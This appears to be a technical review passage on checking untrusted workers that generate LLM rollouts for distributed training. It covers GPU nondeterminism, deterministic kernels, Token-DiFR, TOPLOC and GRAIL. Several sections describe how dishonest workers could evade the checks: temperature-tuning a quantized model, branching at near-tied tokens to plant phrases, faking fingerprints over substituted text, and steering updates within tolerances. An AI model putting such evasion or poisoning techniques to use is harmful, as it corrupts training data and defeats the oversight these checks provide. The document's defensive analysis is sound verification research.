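Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on providers that replaced some share of the answers with those of a quantized model. The table shows power averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%. A value near 0.05 means the test flagged these providers about as often as it raises false alarms.

| Model | Rank test, 4-bit | Similarity test, 4-bit | Rank test, 8-bit | Similarity test, 8-bit |
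|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A worker could therefore run an 8-bit model with little risk of detection at this sample size. The tests can also reject honest providers. One service left out the space at the start of each completion, which shifted the text by one character, and the similarity test flagged it in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

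Differences in settings cause more trouble. Honest providers may use different temperatures, discourage repetition or add standard instructions to the prompt. When TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted both tests to tolerate a range of such settings, neither could detect, with 200 requests, a provider that used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers. The company's own test finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. In four experiments, its power to detect the main substitute ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, with false-alarm rates of at most 6.9% across 26 honest services. But its power was zero against one deployment of an older version of the same model.

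A coordinator is in a better position than these customers because it can tell workers exactly which settings to use. It can therefore allow less variation, so the older tests should retain some of their power. But generating the 100 reference completions these tests use to check one completion still takes far more compute than running a replica. In horizontal training, the other workers' completions could serve as a reference without extra compute, though a smaller and less trustworthy one.

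For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to a model's choice of tools, comparing how often each tool appears in responses to a set of test prompts. With enough samples, this detects any difference in those choices, but it ignores the rest of the text.

Many different generators can pass tests of this kind. Suppose one generator writes AA or BB with equal probability, while another writes AB or BA. They never produce the same text, but each writes A half the time in both positions. Two texts match in one position on average, whether they come from the same generator or different ones, so D = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero for different distributions. It worked well in their experiments because quantization and similar changes usually alter the frequency of tokens at individual positions. A worker who designs text to pass the test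 can avoid altering those frequencies.

Karvonen and colleagues tried a simple attack on a related test, which measures how improbable the submitted tokens are on average. They ran a quantized version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and adjusted its temperature until the average matched the original model's. The test then did little better than chance. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider who knows how it works.

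Poisoning is also hard to detect with these tests because they work on batches. A worker who wants to save money has to replace many rollouts, which makes a difference in the distribution easier to find, but one who wants to plant a phrase may need to replace only a few and can generate the rest honestly. A fixed sampler seed lets the coordinator check each rollout separately. When Karvonen and colleagues gave the provider and the checker the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

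## Why the same seed can produce different tokens

Even with a fixed sampler seed, small rounding differences between machines, or between two runs on one machine, can change a token and everything after it.

### From rounding to a different token

Because computers round after each addition, the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1012. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 at every step and ends with 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds 1008 to 1010.

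Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. FP32, a 32-bit format, has steps 65,536 times smaller. This makes rounding errors much smaller, but the order of operations still affects the result.

A model computes its logits by multiplying large matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products. A kernel, the program a graphics card (GPU) runs for one such operation, divides these sums among the GPU's cores, and how it divides them sets the order of addition.

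That division depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the worker processes together. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rows of four numbers. When one row arrives alone, the kernel splits it between two cores, which amounts to adding the numbers in pairs. When four rows arrive together, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, which it adds from left to right. A worker's batch size changes constantly as requests start and finish, so the rounding in one rollout depends on how many other requests the worker is processing.

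The order of addition also depends on the GPU model. Tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, add products in an order built into the chip, and this order differs between generations. Software libraries also select different kernels for different GPUs. If a worker splits each weight matrix across several GPUs (tensor parallelism), each GPU computes part of a sum, so the number of GPUs also affects the order.

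Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish is rarely the cause, although it is a common explanation. Multiplying the same matrices repeatedly on one GPU gives identical bits every time. The finishing order matters only for atomic additions, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, and text generation rarely uses them.

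Most rounding differences don't change which token is chosen, because one token is much more probable than the others. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs that used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the first chose "know" and the second chose "have".

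Random sampling can also make workers diverge. Suppose one worker places the boundary between two tokens' segments at 0.600 and another places it at 0.602. A draw of 0.601 then selects different tokens, even if neither token is close to being the most probable. This happens only when the draw lands between the two boundaries.

The workers' random draws may also differ despite the shared seed. If the software draws random numbers for a whole batch at once, each rollout's numbers depend on its place in the batch. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving each request its own random number generator. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, calculates the random numbers from a hash of the request's seed (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*).

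### How often replicas diverge

Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs had the same first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common completion appeared only 78 times, so a quorum of two that required an exact match would fail for more than 92% of pairs of honest workers.

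Once two outputs diverge, they seldom converge again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them in batches of changing size. Many outputs matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no matching tokens before the second.

Let r be the probability that two replicas choose the same token when their text so far is identical. If r is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the probability that n tokens all match is

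rⁿ

| Match rate per token, r | All 1,000 tokens match | All 10,000 tokens match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | About 2 in a billion | Practically never |
| 0.997 | 5% | Practically never |
| 0.999 | 37% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 90% |

Karvonen and colleagues measured a match rate of more than 98%, but their checker returns to the submitted text after every mismatch, so free-running replicas would not necessarily match at this rate.

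Measurements by Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, suggest a value of about 0.997 for greedy decoding in BF16 on different GPU models. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits. At a gap of 0.1, the leading token is about 11% more probable than the runner-up, and roughly 1% of positions were at least that close. Changing the GPU model shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. A shift changes the token only if it exceeds the gap and goes in the right direction, so

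probability of a different token ≈ ½ × P(g < size of the shift)

For a shift of 0.063, this gives about 0.3% per token. The formula also shows that extra precision makes changed tokens rarer but never rules them out. When gaps are small, the number of positions at risk is proportional to the size of the shift, so a shift ten times smaller makes changed tokens ten times rarer.

Independence is only an approximation because near-ties cluster, with many in some texts and almost none in others. If half of all rollouts have r = 1 and half have r = 0.998, the average r is 0.999, but 57% of rollouts match over 1,000 tokens, compared with 37% if every rollout had r = 0.999. Working conditions also persist from one step to the next, so two workers that happen to use the same kernels can make identical calculations for a long stretch, until one worker's batch size changes. Cooper and colleagues tested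 a similar formula on 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method. Its predicted divergence rates were typically 1.5 times the measured rates, which is the kind of overestimate clustering would produce.

The differences can affect rewards as well as wording. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two GPU models, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation across configurations was 9 percentage points for accuracy, or almost three problems, and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. In FP32, both standard deviations fell to zero on this test, though small differences remained on others.

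Cooper and colleagues found that using the same GPU model removes much of the disagreement. They compared three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. With ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs, depending on the language model and benchmark. The first difference came after 65 to 208 tokens on average. When they repeated runs on one GPU model, between 0% and 25% of pairs differed, because the composition of the batches had changed.

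### Which settings have to match

Honest workers can return identical bits at full speed if they match enough settings. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without their options for reproducibility. Repeated runs gave identical results when the following stayed the same:

- the GPU model
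- the model weights, in the exact number format used
- the way the work is split across GPUs
- the versions of the software and kernels
- the batch size at each step

Two A100s rented from different companies gave identical results, so the individual card did not matter. The number of requests in the batch affected the results, but the text of the other requests did not. On the A100, updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, while updating it from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

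Cankaya found one exception, atomic additions in a kernel for certain models with integer weights. One such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, gave different probabilities on repeated runs with this kernel but identical probabilities with another. A coordinator would therefore have to specify both the kernel and the weight format.

Batch size is the hardest setting to match because it changes during a run. A coordinator could assign whole batches, such as the 16 completions of a GRPO group, and require each worker to run that batch alone. If the replicas start with identical bits, each completion ends at the same step in both, so the batches shrink identically. But part of the GPU sits idle once the shorter completions finish.

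A coordinator with the right records may not need the same GPU to check a result. Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces a GPU's calculations on an ordinary processor. It follows each kernel's order of addition and imitates the rounding inside the tensor cores. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

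The emulator reproduced the feed-forward layers of a 4-billion-parameter model bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In a test of the attention layer, which relates each token to earlier ones, all 71 million intermediate values matched on a 4,000-token text. The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs, and Cankaya has not yet extended it to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. It is also too slow to check everything. Cankaya estimates that checking a random sample from a large service would occupy tens to hundreds of processors.

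### Software that fixes the order of addition

Several methods remove the need to match some of these settings. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang later adopted the approach. vLLM has a similar mode.

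Batch-invariant kernels do not help when workers use different numbers of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by adding numbers in a fixed tree, first in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The order of addition is the same whether one GPU computes the whole tree or two GPUs each compute half and combine their results at the top.

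They tested this with random sampling and fixed seeds, as a coordinator would when comparing rollouts. Across 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, a model with 8 billion parameters produced an average of 12 different outputs per AIME problem with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels and 1 with the tree-based kernels. In a small GRPO experiment, using the tree-based kernels in the trainer as well increased the share of problems solved on the first attempt to 73%, compared with 60% with ordinary kernels, because the trainer and the generator computed identical probabilities.

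LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, keeps the fast ordinary kernels and corrects their output. It generates a few dozen tokens, then recomputes them in a group of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from the recomputed token. It also replaces the intermediate values stored during fast generation, since their rounding errors could affect later tokens.

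CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches that always have the same number of places, such as 256, and fills empty places with dummy requests. Most ordinary kernels compute every place in a batch the same way, so a request's result doesn't depend on its place. CoRun changes the few operations that don't work this way. In its main test, 32 prompts produced identical tokens and probabilities whether they ran alone or together, but each output was at most 8 tokens long.

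None of these methods makes different GPU models produce the same output. LayerCast, by Yuan and colleagues, makes differences in the text rare by storing weights in BF16 and calculating in FP32. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on the A100, L40S and H100, at most 0.51% of problems gave different text. The underlying numbers still differed, but seldom by enough to change a token.

Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, makes different GPUs produce the same numbers in a model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation. It avoids the tensor cores and uses a basic multiply-and-add instruction whose result a technical standard defines to the last bit. It also chooses the order of addition from the matrix dimensions alone, so the order is the same on every GPU model. The linear layers gave identical bits on all three GPUs in every test.

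ReproFuse leaves attention and some smaller operations unchanged, so their results can still differ between GPUs. The generated text matched on all three GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the text for one problem differed because of a single near-tied token among about 381,000, but the final answer was the same. These tests used greedy decoding, so they do not show how often sampled rollouts would match.

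| Method | What can vary | What must stay the same | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch size | GPU model, number of GPUs, software | 10–33% more time (Zhang and colleagues); 24–36% less throughput (Gond and colleagues); up to 74% less (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Tree-based kernels | Batch size, number of GPUs | GPU model, software | 22–63% more time, including the batch-invariant kernels |
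| LLM-42 | Batch size | GPU model, number of GPUs, software | Up to about 40% less throughput when every request must be reproducible |
| CoRun | Other requests in the batch | GPU model, number of GPUs, software, number of places | 68% more time per generation step in one test |
| LayerCast | All settings, with occasional mismatches | Nothing, but it does not guarantee a match | Reads twice as much weight data per step as BF16 |
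| ReproFuse | GPU model among the three tested; batch size up to 64 | Number of GPUs, software | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

Reported slowdowns from batch-invariant kernels seem contradictory partly because researchers measured different things. Several papers quote a loss of about 20%, which Cankaya describes as a loss of throughput, but the figure comes from Thinking Machines Lab's test of matrix multiplication alone. When the lab tested a whole server, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds, or 62% longer, with batch-invariant kernels that it had made little effort to optimize.

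The overhead also depends heavily on the software. The lower figures in the table come from SGLang and the highest from vLLM. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) also found in *Vosti* that SGLang's reproducible mode generates text faster than vLLM's. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports negligible overhead for batch-invariant generation in its V4 model. Much of the overhead therefore seems to come from immature kernels, and it should fall as developers improve them.

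The evidence on LLM-42 conflicts more directly. Gond and colleagues, who tested one model with 8 billion parameters, found it faster than SGLang's reproducible mode in all but one workload, even when every request had to be reproducible. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels under that condition, which is the one that matters for checking rollouts. In their later tests, LLM-42 discarded 18% of tokens on a model of similar size but 45% on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, where a small rounding difference can send a token through a different part of the network. LLM-42 therefore looks like a poor choice for large mixture-of-experts models.

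CoRun suits rollouts better because a worker can keep most of its places full. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more throughput than with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels. The gain was smallest when a few long outputs kept running after the rest had finished, as happens in reinforcement learning when some reasoning traces are much longer than others.

ReproFuse is faster than LayerCast, but LayerCast is slower than ordinary generation. ReproFuse's matrix multiplications took 2.4 times as long as a tensor-core version at a typical size for generating text, and 5.6 times as long for processing prompts. Because ReproFuse avoids tensor cores, it also loses the main advantage of the H100. The cheaper L40S was faster on four of the five types of linear layer tested.

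A mode described as deterministic may still give different results. Qin and colleagues compared logits bit by bit while changing the batch size, how the software divided prompts, and whether it reused stored calculations. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched every time. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion, the reproducible modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of each kind. In one configuration, only 193 of 296 comparisons between batch sizes matched, partly because the attention kernel changed its method according to the longest text in the batch. Many of these differences would not change a token, but a coordinator should test its own model before it penalizes workers for mismatches.

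Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, and formally proved that such changes cannot affect its logits, provided the compiler and hardware behave as assumed. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's reproducible ones. The guarantee applies only to one GPU model and a fixed software version.

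### Sending replicas to the same GPU model

A coordinator can group GPUs that should produce identical results, as BOINC does with processors. If it gives every worker the same software and settings, it can group them mainly by GPU model. Cankaya's results suggest that this can work, since separate cards of the same model produced identical bits.

Unlike a BOINC class, a GPU class does not guarantee matching results, because a change in batch size can change the result even on the same machine. The coordinator also needs whole-batch assignment, batch-invariant kernels or a system such as CoRun. It should also turn off autotuning, which times several versions of a kernel on each machine and keeps the fastest, because the version it selects can vary by chance. When Cooper and colleagues repeated a search on one A100, the selected version changed for one of nine matrix sizes. Two workers with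 the same GPU could therefore add numbers in different orders.

Classes make scheduling harder because fewer workers can take the second replica. Suppose 100 workers each need ten minutes per task and finish at random times. Of these, 60 have an A100, 36 an H100 and 4 an L40S. If any worker could take the second replica, the average wait would be about 6 seconds. If the worker must be in the same class, the average wait is 10 seconds for the A100, 17 seconds for the H100 and two and a half minutes for the L40S.

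Those waits are short compared with the task, but a small class can easily run out of workers to compare. If three of the four L40S workers disconnect, no one can confirm the fourth's rollouts, and the coordinator has to repeat them in another class. A worker with a rare GPU may be unable to contribute. Small classes also make it more likely that two workers with the same owner receive the same task, unless the coordinator knows who owns each worker.

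A system like ReproFuse could merge the three classes into one. Any worker could then check any other that used the same number of GPUs, and a fault specific to one GPU model would show up as a disagreement. RepOps, a library of reproducible operations, takes a similar approach. Merging the classes this way would slow generation on every machine, so separate classes are probably more efficient for a network that consists mostly of one GPU model.

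### When replicas receive different prompts

Even with reproducible arithmetic, workers using the same seed can produce different tokens if their prompts differ. Cooper and colleagues discovered this when some of their runs continued past midnight. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on different days gave the model different prompts for the same question. The generated text differed between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems, in tests that would otherwise have shown no divergence. This affected both the ordinary system and ReproFuse.

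The result looked just like a hardware difference, and it could make a quorum reject honest work. Suppose one honest worker processes a task before midnight and another after it. Their rollouts differ even though their task seed, sampler seed, weights and kernels all match. The coordinator sends out a third replica, which also runs after midnight and agrees with the second. It then rejects the first rollout and doesn't pay the worker that produced it. Time zones could cause the same problem. If each machine used its local date, workers in Tokyo and California would disagree for 16 or 17 hours a day.

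Cooper and colleagues fixed the date in the template for all their reported experiments. A coordinator can prevent all errors of this kind by filling in the template and sending workers the finished prompt as tokens. Each worker should also return the prompt tokens it used, so that the coordinator can compare them before it compares the rollouts.

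## Comparing rollouts within a tolerance

BOINC's tolerances work only where small differences stay small, which is not true of two separately generated texts. Suppose the rollouts of two honest workers match for the first 200 of 1,000 tokens, then differ where two tokens were almost equally likely, and have little in common afterwards. A coordinator that required 90% of tokens to match would reject both workers. One that required only 20% would accept them, but would also accept a worker that generated 200 honest tokens and invented the other 800. Excusing the first difference because the two tokens were nearly tied doesn't help, since the comparison still can't confirm the text after it.

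Re-scoring, which runs the submitted text through the model in a single pass, avoids this problem. If the worker chose "have" where the checker would have chosen "know", the checker records a small difference and scores the next token as a continuation of "have". A near-tie therefore affects one position instead of the rest of the rollout.

Comparing logits alone still leaves a worker a lot of freedom in choosing tokens. An honest worker will sample a token with a probability of 9% about one time in eleven, so the checker can't reject a rollout just for containing it. A shared sampler seed removes most of that freedom.

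### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues built a re-scoring method around a shared seed and named it Token-DiFR, for "token divergence from reference". It relies on Gumbel-Max sampling, which vLLM and most other inference programs use instead of laying out the probabilities as segments of a line. The software draws a separate random number g(i) for every token in the vocabulary, adds T × g(i) to that token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which the software can produce from a uniform draw u between 0 and 1 as

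g = −ln(−ln u)

With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Two machines with the same seed add the same noise, so they can pick different tokens only if their logits differ.

If v is the token the checker would pick and w is the one the worker submitted, the score at that position is

score = [z(v) + T g(v)] − [z(w) + T g(w)]

The score is zero when the two tokens are the same and grows as the submitted token falls further behind. Here is one position with invented logits and noise, at T = 1:

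| Token | Checker's logit | Shared noise | Total | Score if submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | −0.30 | 1.70 | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.68 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

The checker picks A. An honest worker with a different GPU might compute logits of 1.98 for A and 1.01 for B, so that B wins by 0.01. It submits B and scores only 0.02, while a worker that inserts C scores 1.30. The most probable token can also be wrong. If the noise for B had been 3.00, B's total would have been 4.00, and a worker that submitted A would have scored 2.30.

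If the checker applies a filter such as top-k and the filter excludes the submitted token, the token's score is infinite. Token-DiFR clips every score at a maximum so that one outlier can't determine the result, then averages the clipped scores over a batch of tokens. If 297 of 300 tokens score zero, two score 0.02 and one scores 1.30, the average is about 0.0045.

To decide whether an average is too high, the checker first generates texts on trusted machines, using every GPU model and setup it accepts. It re-scores these texts and sets a threshold that only a small share of honest batches, such as 1%, exceeds.

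Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, using roughly a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. They reported a match rate of more than 98%, which is less impressive given that between 76% and 85% of tokens matched even when the worker used the wrong seed. At most positions, one candidate token is so likely that it is chosen whatever the noise is. Only the other positions provide evidence, so the method needs many tokens.

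The usual measure of detection is the AUC, the probability that a batch from an altered model scores higher than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the hardest of the three models, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. A worker that kept the right weights but stored attention's intermediate values (the KV cache) in 8 bits was harder to catch, with an AUC of 0.92 from 300 tokens and 0.998 from 3,000. Karvonen and colleagues generated at most 512 tokens per prompt, so they had to pool several answers to reach 3,000. A reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens is long enough to check on its own.

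Adjusting a quantized model's temperature defeated the test based on average improbability but not Token-DiFR. The adjusted model's tokens still had to follow the shared noise, and its average score rose slightly.

But an average can hide a few planted tokens. For example, the false equation 2 + 2 = 5 passed a check for tokens outside the top 50. If the logit of "4" is 10 above that of "5", the sampling noise will produce "5" only about once in 22,000 draws, so the planted token will typically score around 10. Over 10,000 tokens, that raises the average by only 0.001. The largest scores make planted tokens easier to detect. Among tokens that passed the checker's filter, scores from honest machines running Llama 3.1 exceeded about 4.5 only once in 100,000. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar case, a bug that made the sampler choose at random between the two most probable tokens 1%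 of the time. The average failed to reveal the bug on the 30-billion-parameter model, but a version that counted only the most extreme scores detected it from 10,000 tokens.

### Where to set the threshold

Honest workers look more like cheating ones when their hardware differs from the checker's. The table compares workers running the 30-billion-parameter model with a checker that used vLLM on one NVIDIA H200. The average scores are unclipped and exclude tokens the checker filtered out.

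| Worker's setup | Matching tokens | Average score | Tokens excluded by the checker's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same setup | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honest, A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 95% | 0.06 | 0.24% |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 0.01 | 0.27% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.14% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.40% |
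| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 | 0.01% |

The honest worker with Hugging Face software looks worse than the worker with 4-bit weights on average score alone. Clipping helps separate them because it limits the honest worker's rare large scores and gives excluded tokens the maximum score.

The alterations this method can detect depend on which machines the coordinator accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues calibrated on the H200 setup alone, they detected every alteration they tested within a few thousand tokens. When they added A100s and workers that split the model across four GPUs, they could no longer detect the change in temperature with the ordinary average. After they added Hugging Face, the 8-bit KV cache became hard to distinguish from the noise among honest workers, but they still detected 4-bit weights and wrong seeds. Detection barely worsened for the two 8-billion-parameter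 models when the hardware varied, and it is unclear whether the larger model's mixture-of-experts design or its software caused the difference.

A coordinator can avoid the worst of this by prescribing the software that workers run. It can also keep a separate threshold for each GPU model and re-score each rollout on the same type of machine that generated it.

A narrow threshold also rejects some honest rollouts. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per rollout, a training step with 4,096 completions would lose about 41 honest ones. A strict coordinator would probably discard exploratory attempts disproportionately, because near-ties are more common where the model is uncertain, so honest rollouts with many uncertain tokens get higher scores.

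Honest workers' results can differ for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues re-scored answers from five commercial services that offered Llama 3.1 and found high scores at three. Two of these used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference, but no score threshold can be used to distinguish a different prompt from a different model.

A wide threshold also gives workers back some ability to select among texts. Exact match accepts only one text per seed, but a tolerance lets a worker take either side of a near-tie and get a different continuation each time. The wrong-seed result can be used to estimate how often near-ties occur. For small d, the probability that the runner-up's total is within d of the winner's is about d times the probability that two independent draws would differ. At d = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 15% for the 30-billion-parameter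 model, or 15 near-ties per 1,000 tokens. A worker that branches at seven of them can produce 2⁷ = 128 texts, more than the 80 attempts used in the padding attack. Seven such choices in a 10,000-token rollout raise the average by at most 0.00007, far less than the difference between an A100 and an H200. Nobody seems to have tested this attack, but an exact-match replica would detect it and Token-DiFR probably would not.

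### Comparing activations

Before a model computes its logits, it represents each position as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. These differ slightly between GPUs and usually differ more when somebody alters the model. Activations can be compared at every position, even where the tokens match, so a check based on them needs much less text. The worker sends a compressed record of its activations, called a fingerprint, and the checker re-scores the text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint.

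*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest activations of the final layer once every 32 tokens. To save space, it stores them as a polynomial that passes through their positions and values. With only two activations, say 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7, the polynomial is the line y = 2x + 4, and two coefficients replace four numbers. A checker whose largest activations are also at positions 3 and 7 gets 10 and 18 back from the line and compares them with its own values. If its largest activations are elsewhere, the line returns meaningless values. TOPLOC accepts the result if the errors stay below three fixed thresholds.

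These thresholds leave only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models. The weakness seems to come more from using the same thresholds for every model than from the fingerprint itself, since Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from a handful of tokens when they fitted a separate threshold for each model to TOPLOC's fingerprints. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, sends a few randomly weighted sums of all the activations and measures their distance from the checker's sums. It reached an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights from two tokens.

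Miahi and Belilovsky describe GRAIL, the proof used on Templar Research's network. For every token, the worker takes the 32 largest activations, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and condenses them into a 4-byte sketch. The tolerance adapts to differences between hardware.

A matching fingerprint shows that a worker ran the right model over a text, but not that the model wrote the text. A worker can put "All hail to the thief" at the start of a solution, run the right model over the result and send a perfect fingerprint. The workers on Templar's network who generated text with a smaller model passed the check in the same way.

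Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this gap but overstate the protection that remains. They argue that fingerprints still remove the main economic reason to cheat, because the worker has to run the right model anyway. But by their own figures, a single pass over finished text has three to five times the throughput of generating it token by token. If the small model costs a tenth as much as honest generation and the final pass costs a quarter, the worker still saves 65% by cheating.

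Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, responded by adding a check on sampling. Its *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the original method could not detect arbitrary text fed through the model or speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or replaces them. TOPLOC v2 makes the Gumbel noise reproducible, so the checker can estimate, within a margin of error, which token the worker should have sampled at every position. This is essentially Token-DiFR's idea combined with a fingerprint.

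The new version also covers models split among several workers, each of which runs some of the layers. If the final output passes, the coordinator accepts everyone's work. If it fails, the coordinator replays the stages in order and penalizes the first worker whose activations are wrong.

Public evidence for TOPLOC v2 is limited. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 penalties in a run of four million samples, a false-positive rate of 0.000925%. This suggests that the tolerance rarely harms honest workers, but the release does not report how many false samples went undetected.

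### Psyche's plan to compare training updates

Psyche, a network for training models over the internet, was designed to compare duplicated work directly. Its participants compute training updates instead of rollouts. An update is a list of numbers, so a small rounding error usually produces a small difference, which a tolerance can allow for.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the plan. Two participants train on the same data, and the network compares their compressed updates, each of which lists the largest components of the change and where they belong. Nous Research proposed three measures because each has blind spots:

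- The Jaccard index divides the number of elements two updates share by the number that appear in either. Updates with components at positions {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5} have an index of 3/5. The index ignores order and size.
- Manhattan distance adds up the differences in value. Nous Research warns that an attacker could make changes cancel out, but the standard definition ignores signs, so they can't. A more real weakness is that ten changes of 1 count the same as one change of 10.
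- Hamming distance counts the positions at which the updates differ, but ignores by how much.

The network would set its limits by measuring how much honest participants differ. An attacker could still push every update slightly in the same direction within those limits. If each update can deviate by 1% of its size, the deviations can add up to ten updates over 1,000 steps. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about a third of an update. Nous Research says empirical study is needed to determine how far an attacker could steer a run this way.

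There is no clear sign that Nous Research has deployed the comparison. Its description of the architecture calls a practical implementation "still an open problem". LambdaClass, which is helping to build Psyche, says in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that selected participants "should recompute" others' work and that the measures "are being explored". According to *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, Nous Research planned to screen the providers of computing power for the test network.

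Psyche later trained a production model, which Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes as secured by the consensus of the Solana blockchain. That consensus covers the state of the run, such as who takes part and which step comes next, but doesn't establish that an update is correct. Psyche's quorum of witnesses doesn't establish this either, since their compressed records serve to confirm that participants shared their results.

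### Trusted checkers and other workers

Token-DiFR, TOPLOC and GRAIL all assume a checker that the coordinator trusts and that has the same weights as the worker. Token-DiFR also needs the sampler seed and the worker's exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a shared seed lets a checker verify any logged request afterwards, so a coordinator can store rollouts and decide later which to re-score.

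A coordinator without enough trusted machines could ask a second worker to re-score the first one's text. But if the second worker returns only "pass" or "fail", it can report "pass" without doing the work, just as a worker in a prime search can answer "not prime" without testing the number. Asking the second worker for the tokens it would have picked helps only a little more, because it can copy the submitted text and change 2% of it.

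Activation fingerprints fit this arrangement better. Both workers would send fingerprints of the same text, without seeing each other's, and the coordinator would compare them within a tolerance. A worker can't easily produce a matching fingerprint without running the model, so a match would show that both workers ran it over the text. The coordinator would still depend on the second worker to report honestly whether the tokens followed the shared noise.

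| Method | What it compares | Shared sampler seed | Use between untrusted workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Submitted tokens with those the checker would pick | Yes, unless decoding is greedy | Weak, because the second worker can invent its verdict |
| TOPLOC, GRAIL, Activation-DiFR | Activations on the same text | No | Possible, but doesn't check sampling |
| TOPLOC v2 | Activations and sampling | Yes | Possible for the activations |
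| Psyche's measures | Training updates from the same data | Not applicable | Intended for this |

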